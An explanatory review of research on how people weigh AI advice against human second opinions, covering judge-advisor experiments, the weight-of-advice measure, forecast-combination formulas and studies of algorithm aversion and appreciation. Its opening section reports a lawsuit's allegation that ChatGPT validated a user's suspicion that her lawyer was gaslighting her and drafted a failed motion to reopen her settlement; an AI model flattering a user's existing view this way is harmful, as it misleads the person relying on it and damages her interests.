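# How people weigh AI advice against human second opinions on major decisions

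## The judge-advisor experiment and how reliance is measured

People who face a major decision, such as whether to have an operation, change careers or settle a lawsuit, usually talk it over first with a friend, relative, doctor or lawyer. Many now ask an AI system, and some ask both. Psychologists were studying how people use advice long before ChatGPT, and research on AI advice borrows most of its methods and vocabulary from that work. The central question is how far a person's decision moves toward what an advisor recommends. How far it should move is a separate question that depends on how good the advisor is, so following an AI closely is a mistake only if the AI deserves less weight than it gets.

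In a complaint against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed in the federal court for northern Illinois, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) describes such a decision. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024 and wanted to reopen the case a year later. Her lawyer told her that she could not, because she had signed a release and the court had dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning permanently. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT concluded that he was. She fired him and filed a motion to reopen the case, which ChatGPT had drafted. The court refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

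These are the insurer's allegations, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. The suit was still pending in October 2026, when *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) described OpenAI's case for dismissal. OpenAI argues, in part, that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge and intent that the insurer's claims require.

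In advice research, the *judge* is the person who receives advice and makes the final decision, and *advisors* recommend but do not decide. Dela Torre was the judge, and her lawyer and ChatGPT were her advisors. (From here on, "judge" always has this meaning, and the one in a courtroom is "the court".) We can't tell how much either advisor influenced her, because she wanted to reopen the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT and might have fired the lawyer anyway. Measuring an advisor's influence requires knowing what the person thought beforehand and what they would have done without the advice, and anecdotes rarely include either.

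### Two estimates with advice in between

The standard experiment for studying how people use advice is the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The judge first estimates an unknown quantity alone, then sees an estimate that the advisor made independently, and finally gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. Some experimenters pay judges for the accuracy of their final estimate, which gives judges a reason to report their best guess and take the advice seriously.

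A recent example is the first experiment in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025). The judges were 189 students, who estimated the air distance between pairs of European capitals. They did ten practice trials without advice and then twenty more. On each trial they gave a first estimate, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and then gave a final estimate with a new rating. In the last twenty trials, two of the three groups saw an earlier participant's estimate before giving their final one. One group had the same advisor throughout, and the other had a newly drawn advisor each time. The third group got no advice but still answered twice, because people improve with practice even without advice.

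The advisors were human, and the experiment measured behaviour. Nothing was at stake for the students, who each received a flat €5 however good their estimates were. The task was also hard. On the practice trials, the students' first estimates were off by 64% on average, while the advice that others would later receive was off by 43%. These conditions are very different from those of a disability settlement, but the design records the judge's opinion immediately before and after the advice, and both can be compared with a known true answer.

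### The weight of advice

The usual measure is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge's first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 112. The judge has moved 12 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight is 12/40, or 0.30. A final estimate of 100 would give a weight of 0, the midpoint of 120 would give 0.5, and 140 would give 1.

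This formula doesn't include the true answer, so the weight in the example is 0.30 whatever that answer is. If it is 112, the judge's final estimate is exactly right. If it is 150, the judge should have moved much further toward the advice, and if it is 95, any movement toward the advice made the estimate worse. A high weight on AI advice therefore means that the AI had influence, but we need other information to determine whether it had too much.

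*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) provides the best baseline for how much people normally rely on advice. It pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found that judges moved 39% of the way to the advice on average. They moved 32% of the way when the experimenter's description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The judge's age, sex and culture made no detectable difference, although the data included very few children or people over 65.

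It is less clear from this analysis whether judges can recognise good advice when nobody labels it, because Bailey and colleagues could code the actual accuracy of the advice for only 35% of their effects and left it out of their main model. When the description was neutral, judges moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a stock forecast. Most major personal decisions look more like the second kind, so the overall 39% may understate how much people rely on advice about them.

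The true average may be somewhat lower than this baseline, since Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, with studies that found low weights apparently missing from the literature. Judge and advisor interacted only through a computer in 111 of the 129 datasets and met face to face in just two. The "human advice" in this literature is therefore mostly a number on a screen, without the acquaintance or discussion involved in getting a second opinion from a friend. The searches also ended in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the figures are a reference point for older advice research, not a forecast of how people treat a current chatbot.

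When judge and advisor are equally accurate and err independently, the best policy is to average their estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The best weight differs if one is more accurate than the other. Judges typically give equally good advice less than 0.5. Researchers call this *egocentric discounting*, the tendency to give one's own first opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants. Schultze and colleagues count it among the most robust results in the field, along with the findings that judges give more weight to better advice and that taking independent, well-meant advice makes their estimates more accurate.

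Judges may be discounting advice even when they give 48% weight to advisors who sound good. As Bailey and colleagues point out, an advisor who is better than the judge should arguably get more than half.

A common explanation for why judges discount advice is that they know the reasons behind their own estimate but see only the advisor's conclusion. This fits the finding that people take more advice when the question is difficult or they think they know little about it. If this explanation is right, judges should discount an advisor less when it gives its reasons at length, as chatbots do. The standard experiment cannot test this because the advice is only a number, given without reasons.

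### Where the number misleads

The weight is undefined when the advice equals the judge's first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, even a small revision can produce a large weight. With a first estimate of 100 and advice of 102, a judge who moves to 105 on second thought gets a weight of 2.5.

This is a serious gap here because ChatGPT, according to the insurer, agreed with Dela Torre, who already leaned toward reopening the settlement. Schultze and colleagues mention that advice can validate a judge's first opinion as well as improve accuracy. An advisor who validates a plan may leave it unchanged but make someone much surer of it and readier to dismiss the next person who objects. Confidence ratings before and after the advice can capture some of this.

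A second problem is how to handle weights below 0 or above 1. A judge who reacts against the advice and goes from 100 down to 90 has a weight of −0.25. Researchers typically record this as 0, and many also cap values above 1. If another judge has a weight of 0.25, the true average of the two is 0, but the correction raises it to 0.125. Bailey and colleagues warn that the practice biases results toward finding that people take advice, though they think the effect is generally small because most final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice. The bias could be larger when some people actively distrust the advisor, because someone who moves away from an AI's recommendation would get the same score as someone who ignores it.

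Averages are the bigger problem, because very few judges may behave like the average one. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that across four earlier experiments, judges chose one of the two estimates in close to half of the cases, averaged them in about a fifth, and combined them in some other proportion in the rest. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three advice studies, one of them on advice from algorithms, and found the same three peaks in each, corresponding to people who declined the advice, people who compromised and people who adopted it outright. In Himmelstein's model, judges first choose quickly among these three options, and only those who compromise then make the more effortful decision about how far to move.

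Suppose four of ten judges ignore the advice, four split the difference and two adopt it. Their average weight is 0.4, the same as if all ten had moved 40% of the way. If the advice is badly wrong, everyone in the second group ends up with a moderately worse estimate, while in the first group two people take on the whole error and four are unaffected. For a major decision, it matters whether an experiment that raises the average from 0.4 to 0.5 moved everyone a little or turned one person from ignoring the advice to adopting it completely.

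The weight also varies with how far the advice is from the judge's initial estimate. In the capital-city data that Himmelstein reanalysed, judges discounted advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. A comparison between an AI and a human advisor is therefore hard to interpret unless both give the same advice, or at least advice equally far from the judge's initial estimate.

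The formula also misses the effect of advice on a judge's later first estimates, which was the main subject of the experiments by Schultze and colleagues. They found that judges who received advice, particularly good advice, made better first estimates on later problems. The formula treats these estimates as the judge's own opinion, although they partly reflect the advisor's influence. The same may well be true of people who consult the same chatbot every day, but a one-off experiment would not show it.

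### When the decision is a choice or a plan

The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues covers only numerical estimates, where a judge can move partway toward the advice. Someone deciding whether to have an operation can't do that, so researchers need other measures for decisions between distinct options. The simplest is the *switching rate*, which is how often the judge changes to the advisor's option when the advisor disagrees with the judge's first choice. Including cases of initial agreement can make the advice look more influential than it was. If 80 of 100 people would have chosen the AI's option anyway, then "90% followed the AI" means that half of the other 20 switched.

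The switching rate, like the weight of advice, measures influence but not accuracy. When the right answer is known, researchers can also measure *over-reliance*, which is following AI advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting AI advice that is right. In an invented example, a judge and an AI disagree in 100 cases, each with two options, and the AI is right in 80 of them.

| | AI is right (80 cases) | AI is wrong (20 cases) |
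|---|---|---|
| Judge switches to the AI's option | 50 | 10 (over-reliance) |
| Judge keeps the first choice | 30 (under-reliance) | 10 |

The judge in the table switches to the AI's advice in 60% of cases. The judge follows half of the wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejects 37.5% of the right advice (under-reliance). Over-reliance causes 10 wrong decisions and under-reliance causes 30, because the AI is right in 80 of the 100 cases. A judge who always switched would have an over-reliance rate of 100% but would be right in 80 cases, compared with 60 for this judge. An over-reliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI was wrong. This matters more as AI systems improve, because the same rate of following wrong advice produces fewer bad decisions. Catching the remaining errors is still important, particularly when a single one could wipe out someone's savings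 or harm their health.

The right answer to a real decision is often hard to determine. Dela Torre had a ruling about five weeks after she took ChatGPT's advice, but someone who changes careers may wait years to find out whether it was a good choice, and never sees what would have happened otherwise. An experimenter can construct a case with a known answer, but participants are then deciding about an invented life or somebody else's.

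Older research has not really bridged this gap. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues sorted 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 into two streams, laboratory experiments and observational studies of decisions in organisations. The experiments can isolate the effect of advice, but usually on questions that matter little to participants. The observational studies look at decisions with real consequences, where it is much harder to tell what people would have done without the advice.

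Researchers use all of these measures to compare AI advisors with human ones, and they often describe the results with two terms. *Algorithm aversion* is relying less on an algorithm than on a human whose advice is no better. *Algorithm appreciation* is relying more on advice when told it comes from an algorithm than when told the same advice comes from a person. Researchers disagree about which is more common. Both terms describe a difference between advisors, so finding either one doesn't establish whether people gave the AI's advice the right weight. For example, a judge who gives a person's advice a weight of 0.3 and the same advice from an algorithm a weight of 0.45 shows appreciation, but may still be giving a very accurate algorithm far too little weight.

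## How much weight each opinion deserves

For numerical estimates, a formula gives the weight each advisor deserves, based on the typical size of each advisor's errors and how similar the two advisors' errors are. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces the formula to Bates and Granger (1969), who sought the best way to combine two forecasts of the same quantity.

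### The weight that minimises error

Suppose a house buyer asks an AI and a human what a house is worth. Both advisors are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero over many houses. The AI's errors have a standard deviation of $10,000, so if they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of its estimates are within $10,000 of the true value. The human's errors have a standard deviation of $15,000.

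The *error correlation*, r, measures how strongly two advisors tend to err in the same direction on the same cases. It is 1 if their errors rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if there is no such pattern, and negative if one advisor tends to guess too high when the other guesses too low.

Call the AI's spread s1 and the human's s2. If the human gets a weight of w and the AI gets the rest, then

combined error = (1 − w) × AI's error + w × human's error

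Squaring this and averaging over many houses gives the variance, which is the square of the combined estimate's spread:

variance = (1 − w)²·s1² + w²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

The first two terms are the noise that each advisor contributes, and the third is the overlap between them. As w changes, the variance traces a U-shaped curve, and the best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero. Setting the slope to zero and collecting the terms that contain w gives

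w·(s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2) = s1² − r·s1·s2

so the best weight on the human is

w = (s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

If the errors are uncorrelated, the human's opinion deserves a weight of 100/325, or about 0.31, and the combined spread falls to 8.3. The buyer does better with both opinions than with the AI alone, even though the human is the weaker advisor. If r is 0.6, the human's opinion deserves a weight of 10/145, or about 0.07, and the spread stays very close to 10. The table compares these results with a simple average.

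| Error correlation | Best weight on the human | Spread with that weight | Spread with a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | none | 10.0 (AI alone) | 11.9 |

The human's weight reaches zero when r is 10/15, or about 0.67. Above that, the formula gives a negative weight, so the buyer should adjust the AI's estimate away from the human's. This is because the two advisors mostly make the same errors but the human makes them larger, so a human estimate above the AI's suggests that the AI's is too high as well. Using a negative weight would require knowing r quite precisely, which nobody does for a single major decision, so the sensible weight in practice is zero.

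The same formula gives the ideal weight of advice if the first estimate is the judge's own. A buyer with a spread of 15 who consults an AI with a spread of 10 should move 69% of the way to the AI's estimate if their errors are uncorrelated. The judges in the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled moved 39% of the way on average, though their advisors were usually not known to be better than the judges.

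Newbold and Granger (1974) extended the method to more than two forecasts. If the spread of the buyer's own errors is 20 and the three sets of errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are about 59% for the AI, 26% for the human advisor and 15% for the buyer's guess.

### Why a weaker advisor can be worth asking

A second advisor whose errors differ from the first's can be more useful than a more accurate one who tends to repeat them. Suppose the buyer could consult a second AI, as accurate as the first, whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first one's. Averaging the two estimates would reduce the spread only from 10 to 9.7. A human with a spread of 30, three times the AI's, and errors uncorrelated with the AI's would deserve a weight of only 0.1, but adding their estimate at that weight would reduce the spread to 9.5.

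Uncorrelated errors are unusual, however. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, reports that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so, and recommends using different data and methods to make them more independent. This is a reason for someone facing a major decision to consult a person who has seen the house or knows the family, and who hasn't only read the same web pages as the AI.

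The correlation matters more as AI improves. If the AI's spread falls from 10 to 5 and the human's stays at 15, the human's weight drops to 0.10 when their errors are uncorrelated and to zero when the correlation is 0.33. A person whose estimate was worth including a few years ago may therefore add nothing to a current model's estimate, unless that person has information the model lacks.

Ignoring the correlation can make a helpful second opinion harmful. A buyer who gives the human opinion a weight of 0.31 when r is actually 0.6 gets a combined spread of 10.4, which is wider than the AI's alone. The buyer is also likely to be overconfident, expecting the spread of 8.3 that uncorrelated errors would have produced.

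### Averaging or choosing

People rarely know the spreads or the correlation, so they need rules that work without them. Two simple rules are to average the estimates and to choose the one that seems better.

Averaging works because estimates often fall on opposite sides of the truth, which *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) calls *bracketing*. If a house is worth 300 and the estimates are 290 and 320, the errors are 10 and 20, or 15 on average, but the average estimate of 305 is off by only 5. If the estimates are 310 and 320, the average estimate is off by 15, the same as the average of the two errors. The average estimate's error is therefore never larger than the error you'd expect from picking one of the two at random, and it is smaller whenever they bracket the truth. Larrick and Soll found that many people think the average will be no more accurate than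 a typical single estimate.

Choosing one opinion can still beat averaging if one advisor is much better and the judge can tell which. In Soll and Larrick's 2009 model, as summarised by Bednarik and Schultze, the better strategy depends on the difference in ability, how likely the judge is to recognise it, and how much the two opinions overlap. In the model, averaging does better in most situations, but choosing does better when the difference is large and easy to see, particularly if the judge and advisor share a bias.

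If two advisors' errors are uncorrelated, a simple average beats the better advisor alone until the other's error variance is three times as large, or its spread about 1.7 times as large. The human in the example has 1.5 times the AI's spread, so averaging still beats the AI alone, with a spread of 9.0. But if their errors have a correlation above 0.25, the average is worse than the AI alone. Splitting the difference between a strong AI and a weaker human can therefore easily be worse than using just the AI's estimate, even though it may feel fair to both.

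Bednarik and Schultze add the option of weighting the estimates by perceived accuracy, and calculate what happens if judges misperceive it. Suppose our buyer's errors have a spread of 15 and the AI's have a spread of 10, with no correlation between them, but the buyer thinks the AI's errors are about 15% larger than their own. A buyer who chooses one estimate would ignore the AI and keep a spread of 15. Weighting would give the AI 43% and reduce the spread to 9.6. Averaging would reduce it to 9.0, close to the best possible 8.3. A wrong belief about who is more accurate therefore does much more harm when the buyer chooses one estimate than when they combine the two. Bednarik and Schultze find that weighting beats averaging if the judge has a rough idea of a real difference in ability, and that averaging is safer if the difference is small or hard to detect.

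### What averaging cannot fix

All of this assumes the advisors are unbiased. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, random error and a constant bias. Averaging reduces the random error but not a bias that both advisors share.

Suppose both advisors work from a listing that omits the risk of flooding, and both overvalue the house by 20 on top of their random errors. The typical error (the root mean square) is 22.4 for the AI alone and 21.7 for the best combination of the two. Adding ten more advisors with the same listing wouldn't help much either, but adding one who had seen the street flooded would. Judges can also create a shared bias. Someone who gives an AI and a friend the same flattering account of a business idea may get two encouraging answers that mostly reflect the account.

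Plans can't be averaged like numbers, and a compromise between two sensible plans may be worse than either, so a weaker advisor's opinion may not help when a judge must choose between them. Suppose an AI picks the better of two options 80% of the time, a human does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 38% of cases, and the AI is right in 63% of those. A judge who knows only these rates should follow the AI every time. The human's opinion can change the decision only if the judge knows something more, for example that the human is unusually sure or has relevant knowledge of this case.

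The standard formula minimises squared error, so it treats guessing too high as no worse than guessing too low. *Forecast combinations* notes that the best weights can change a lot if one mistake is worse than the other.

### Refining an estimate and catching a serious error

A second opinion can make an estimate somewhat more accurate, which is what the formula is about. It can also catch a serious error, but weighing opinions for that purpose needs a different rule.

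In an example with invented numbers, an AI approves 1,000 house purchases, 20 of which have a serious hidden flaw, such as a disputed title. Each buyer then shows the plan to a friend, and the friends object to 12 of the 20 flawed purchases and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Of these 110 objections, 12, or 11%, are correct. If buyers only had to decide who was more likely to be right, they should side with the AI when a friend objects.

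But buyers can also have a lawyer check the purchase. Suppose a flawed purchase costs the buyer $100,000, and a lawyer can reliably find the flaw for $1,000. Checking all 110 purchases costs $110,000 and prevents $1.2 million in losses on the 12 flawed ones. Walking away from all 110 would prevent the same losses, but the buyers would also give up 98 sound purchases. If each of those is worth $20,000 to its buyer, they would lose nearly $2 million.

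An objection can therefore be worth investigating even if it is probably wrong. Checking is worthwhile if the chance that the objection is right, multiplied by the loss it could prevent, exceeds the cost of the check. In this example, a check is worth up to about $10,900. The calculation doesn't involve averaging the opinions or judging which advisor is better overall.

Of the 890 purchases that drew no objection, 8 are still flawed, so the friend's approval lowers the risk of a flawed purchase from 2% to 0.9%. This helps, but not enough to justify skipping other precautions on a large purchase.

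Error correlation matters for this job too, but here the question is whether the human notices the errors that the AI misses. A friend whose valuations have a correlation of 0.8 with the AI's deserves no weight on the price, but may be the only one to notice that the seller doesn't own the garden. We can't judge how well people notice such errors from studies of how accurately they estimate things.

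### How people compare with the benchmark

In experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, people did better when they could not form an opinion of their own. In the first experiment, 67 students estimated the calories in various foods and earned a small bonus for each answer within 15% of the truth. One group gave an estimate and then saw five more from other people. The other group saw six estimates from people who knew what the food was, but the experimenters hid its name from this group by replacing it with a letter.

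The students who knew the food started with an average error of 91 calories and reduced it to 76 after seeing the advice. Those who didn't know what they were estimating had an average error of 66, and a plain average of the six opinions would have had an error of 55. The students who knew the food kept their first answer in 52.5% of cases. Although they had six opinions available, their final estimates were about as accurate as an average of two randomly drawn ones.

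In a second experiment, nobody had to give a first estimate, and knowing the name of the food led to about the same errors as before (76 against 66), so asking for a first estimate had not caused the problem. In a third, students first gave an estimate without the name and then learned it. They changed their answer about 80% of the time and became no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 44% to 60%.

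Despite these results, thinking before consulting an AI can still be useful. The students had five or six opinions from people about as knowledgeable as they were, so their own view could add little. Someone who consults only one AI has fewer opinions to draw on, so their own independent view is worth more. The mistake is in how people weight that view once they have it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel give the example of a panel of doctors who drew up guidelines on gallbladder surgery. The panel's administrator combined the doctors' views with an averaging formula and was not allowed to express an opinion.

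People seem to combine opinions better when none of them is their own. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining two other people's estimates. Both groups had received the same feedback about past accuracy. Someone with no opinion of their own may therefore tend to average an AI's estimate with a human's. This is reasonable if the two are similarly accurate, but it gives the human's estimate too much weight if the AI is far more accurate.

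Soll and Mannes also tested two explanations for why people discount advice. The common one is that people can see only their own reasons, and the alternative is that they think they are better judges than their advisers. Neither adequately explained the results. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel favour the first explanation, so the cause of egocentric discounting is still disputed.

### Competence and confidence

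*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a statistical model that made the best use of everything the participants had been shown. The 89 participants watched moving dots for half a second, estimated their direction and rated their own confidence. They then saw an artificial advisor's estimate and confidence before giving a final answer, and were paid for accuracy. Each person worked with seven advisors, all simulations built from that person's own results, not AI models. Some advisors were 20 percentage points more or less accurate than the participant, and others were equally accurate but expressed more or less confidence.

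In the first experiment, advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51% on average. Participants moved 36% of the way toward the advice, although the advisors were about as accurate as they were, which justified moving 50%. With the most accurate advisor, participants improved by 16 points but still scored 6 points lower than if they had copied every answer. The best possible use of the advice would have added another 12 points.

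Participants noticed which advisors were better, but an advisor's accuracy affected their reliance only about a third as strongly as it should have, and its average confidence about twice as strongly. An advisor whose average confidence was higher by some number of points gained about as much influence as one whose accuracy was higher by the same number. This matters for advice from both chatbots and people, since either can sound certain without being right.

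In the second experiment, participants saw their own accuracy and the advisor's before each round. They moved 35% of the way toward the advisor's answer, and their use of advice was no closer to the ideal overall. Telling people that an AI is more accurate than they are may therefore do little by itself to improve how they use its advice. A University of Milano-Bicocca statement on the study (2026) compares the problem to thinking that an expert knows more on average, "but not in this particular case".

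A task with dot patterns is very different from a decision about surgery or a house, and participants saw no reasons for the advice. Still, the study rules out some simple explanations, because participants got feedback after every trial and, in the second experiment, knew exactly how good the advisor was.

### Knowing something the AI does not

People are sometimes right to think "not in this particular case", because they know something the AI doesn't, so no fixed weight on its advice is right for every case. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. As expected, participants gave the algorithm about the same weight every time, whether or not they had valuable information of their own. The researchers call this *naive advice weighting*.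 It led participants to follow the algorithm too closely when they knew something important and too little when they didn't, and it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Suppose an AI values a house at 300 and the buyer thinks it is worth 320. The buyer then learns that the roof needs repairs costing 40, which the AI doesn't know about, and lowers their estimate to 280. Averaging the two estimates now gives 290, compared with 310 before, so the average reflects only half of the repair cost. It would be better to subtract the full 40 from the AI's 300, which gives 260.

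Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced the error in two further experiments. Showing people which information the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even if they couldn't see how it worked. Encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information cut the error by 34%.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and failed to allow for the overlap between the two (working paper; abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). Unless these mistakes could be corrected, it was usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) also treats the value of AI assistance as depending on what the AI adds to the information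 a person already has.

A human advisor's opinion can be more useful if the question focuses on what the AI doesn't know. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much the prediction should change because of information the algorithm lacks. They proved that the second method is more accurate if people are inconsistent in how they use the information the algorithm already has, and experiments with students and online workers supported this. A buyer who already has an AI's valuation of a house may therefore learn more by asking a friend "What do you know about this house that the AI doesn't, and how much does it change the price?" than by asking what the house is worth.

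## How much people rely on AI and on human advice

Researchers usually test whether people treat AI advice differently from human advice by giving each participant only one kind and comparing how far the two groups change their answers toward it. In some experiments, people relied less on the AI's advice, in others they relied more, and in some recent ones there was hardly any difference. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different tasks and compared the AI with very different human advisers.

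### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes how the belief that people resist algorithms became received wisdom through anecdotes, decades before anyone tested it. In one such anecdote, the psychologist Paul Meehl, who published a book in 1954 on how statistical formulas outperform human experts at prediction, noted that the experts were sceptical. The early tests had mixed results. People relied on friends more than on recommender systems when choosing books, films and jokes. When they imagined being patients, they followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's. But in a 1998 experiment with logic problems, people agreed more with an argument from an "expert system" than with the same argument from a human, and a follow-up found that they still did so after seeing the system make mistakes.

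Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and a human one, which was either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, although they were more tolerant of their own and other participants' mistakes. This lowered their accuracy, because the algorithm was more accurate on average than a single participant.

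By contrast, participants in the control groups, who had not seen the algorithm err, chose it more often than the human estimate, as Logg and colleagues point out. Dietvorst and his co-authors were clear that their finding was about the effect of seeing errors, but other researchers cited it as proof that people generally distrust algorithms. One 2017 paper cited it as evidence that "humans are trusted more than computers".

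Logg and colleagues tested for that general distrust by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the description of its source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. People whose final guesses were accurate were entered into a raffle for $10. The advice was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study. The experimenters told one group this, and told the other that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

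The group that read the word "algorithm" gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, and the other group gave it 0.30. The weights varied far more within each group (standard deviation about 0.36) than between the two averages, so many people in the "algorithm" group must have given the advice less weight than the typical person in the other group.

Both groups moved their estimates much too little toward the advice, which was only one pound off the photographed person's actual weight of 164 pounds. Someone who first guessed 144 would have ended up at about 150 by giving the advice a weight of 0.30, and at about 153 by giving it 0.45. Copying the advice would have removed nearly all of the error. Algorithm appreciation made people more accurate here because it offset part of their egocentric discounting.

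The other experiments in the paper tried different tasks and comparisons:

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 215 | Forecast songs' positions in the next US chart | More weight on the "algorithm" |
| 1C | 286 | Predict how someone would judge a potential romantic partner | More weight on the "algorithm" |
| 1D | 199 researchers | Predict the result of 1C | Predicted the opposite |
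| 2 | 154 | Guess body weight, with the two sources presented together or separately | Appreciation either way |
| 3 | 403 | Choose whose estimate decides a bonus: a statistical model's or a human's | Weaker appreciation when the human estimate was their own |
| 4 | 301 lay people, 70 national security experts | Guess body weight and make forecasts | Experts relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate for it |

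People in these experiments may have chosen the algorithm because they expected it to be more accurate, not because they like algorithms for their own sake. In the second experiment, the choice was between "an algorithm" and "another participant", and someone who knew nothing else about the two could sensibly expect the algorithm to do better than one random stranger. The first experiment partly avoids this problem because both descriptions mentioned a group of earlier participants, but people may still have assumed that the algorithm did something cleverer than take an average. Logg and colleagues accept that the effect reflects what people infer about the source.

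### Why the two findings are compatible

Dietvorst's experiments tested whether people abandon an algorithm after watching it fail, while Logg's tested whether people give the same number more or less weight when they think an algorithm produced it. Both effects can occur, and the way each team measured reliance makes their results look further apart than they are.

Suppose someone gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and another person's advice a weight of 0.30. In Logg's design, she shows algorithm appreciation. If she instead has to choose between the algorithm's estimate and her own, she will probably choose her own, because she gives it 55% of the weight, and so she looks averse to algorithms. In both cases, she trusts the algorithm more than another person but less than herself. The third experiment in the table fits this pattern.

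A forced choice also exaggerates some changes and hides others. If seeing an error reduces the weight someone gives an algorithm from 0.55 to 0.45, the person may switch from always choosing it to never choosing it. A fall from 0.45 to 0.10 is much bigger but wouldn't change the choice. So a large drop in the share of people who choose an algorithm could come from a small loss of trust among people who had given it a weight near 0.5.

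The studies also differ in what participants knew about the advisor. Participants in Logg's first experiment had no record of the algorithm's performance, like someone consulting an unfamiliar system for the first time. Regular users of a chatbot are more like Dietvorst's participants because they have seen it make mistakes, though they have also seen it succeed many times.

### ChatGPT compared with fellow students

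*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) tested advice from a real chatbot, rather than an average of old guesses, at the University of Osaka. Students read news articles that combined human-written text with text from GPT-2, an early language model, and estimated how much of each article a human had written. They then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT, running GPT-4, or another student in the same session, and could change their own. The experiment used the weight of advice to measure how far students changed their estimates in response.

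The students gave ChatGPT more weight than they gave each other, and they improved more with its advice because its estimates were better. Unlike in Logg's study, the advice itself differed as well as the label, and the AI deserved more weight than a fellow student. Fu and Hanaki cite a review of 56 studies in which people correctly identified AI-generated material only 56% of the time, and AI-generated text only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

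The students may also have thought that an AI would naturally be good at recognising AI-written text, which isn't always true. Fu and Hanaki cite one study in which GPT-4 detected AI-generated news with over 95% accuracy, but others in which public detection tools did only slightly better than chance. They conclude that relying on AI to detect AI text helps only if the tool is good enough. Reliance on AI for this task is weak evidence of how people would treat its opinion on a marriage or a job offer.

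In an additional experiment, students gave more weight to advice from linguists than to advice from other students, so part of ChatGPT's advantage in the main experiment may have come from comparing it with people who had no special knowledge. The comparison between linguists and ChatGPT was inconclusive. Linguists' advice got less weight than ChatGPT's did in the main experiment, but more than ChatGPT's did in the additional one. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI detection changed between the two experiments. That's plausible, but two groups of students aren't enough to establish a trend.

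Fu and Hanaki also looked separately at whether students used advice and how far they moved toward it. Students were more likely to use advice that was far from their first answer, but when they used it, they moved a smaller share of the way.

### How the starting opinion changes the response

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, show how strongly people's response to AI advice depends on what they already believed. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) They asked 377 people in the United States to look at 160 photographs of faces and state the probability that each person pictured was over 21. An "AI Assistant" based on a machine-learning model then showed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants gave a new probability. The researchers paid participants according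 to the accuracy of one randomly selected answer, given either before or after the advice.

On average, participants moved their answers 7 percentage points toward the recommendation. They moved most when it contradicted a strong belief and hardly at all when it confirmed one. For every additional 10 points between someone's first answer and the recommendation, they moved roughly 3 points more.

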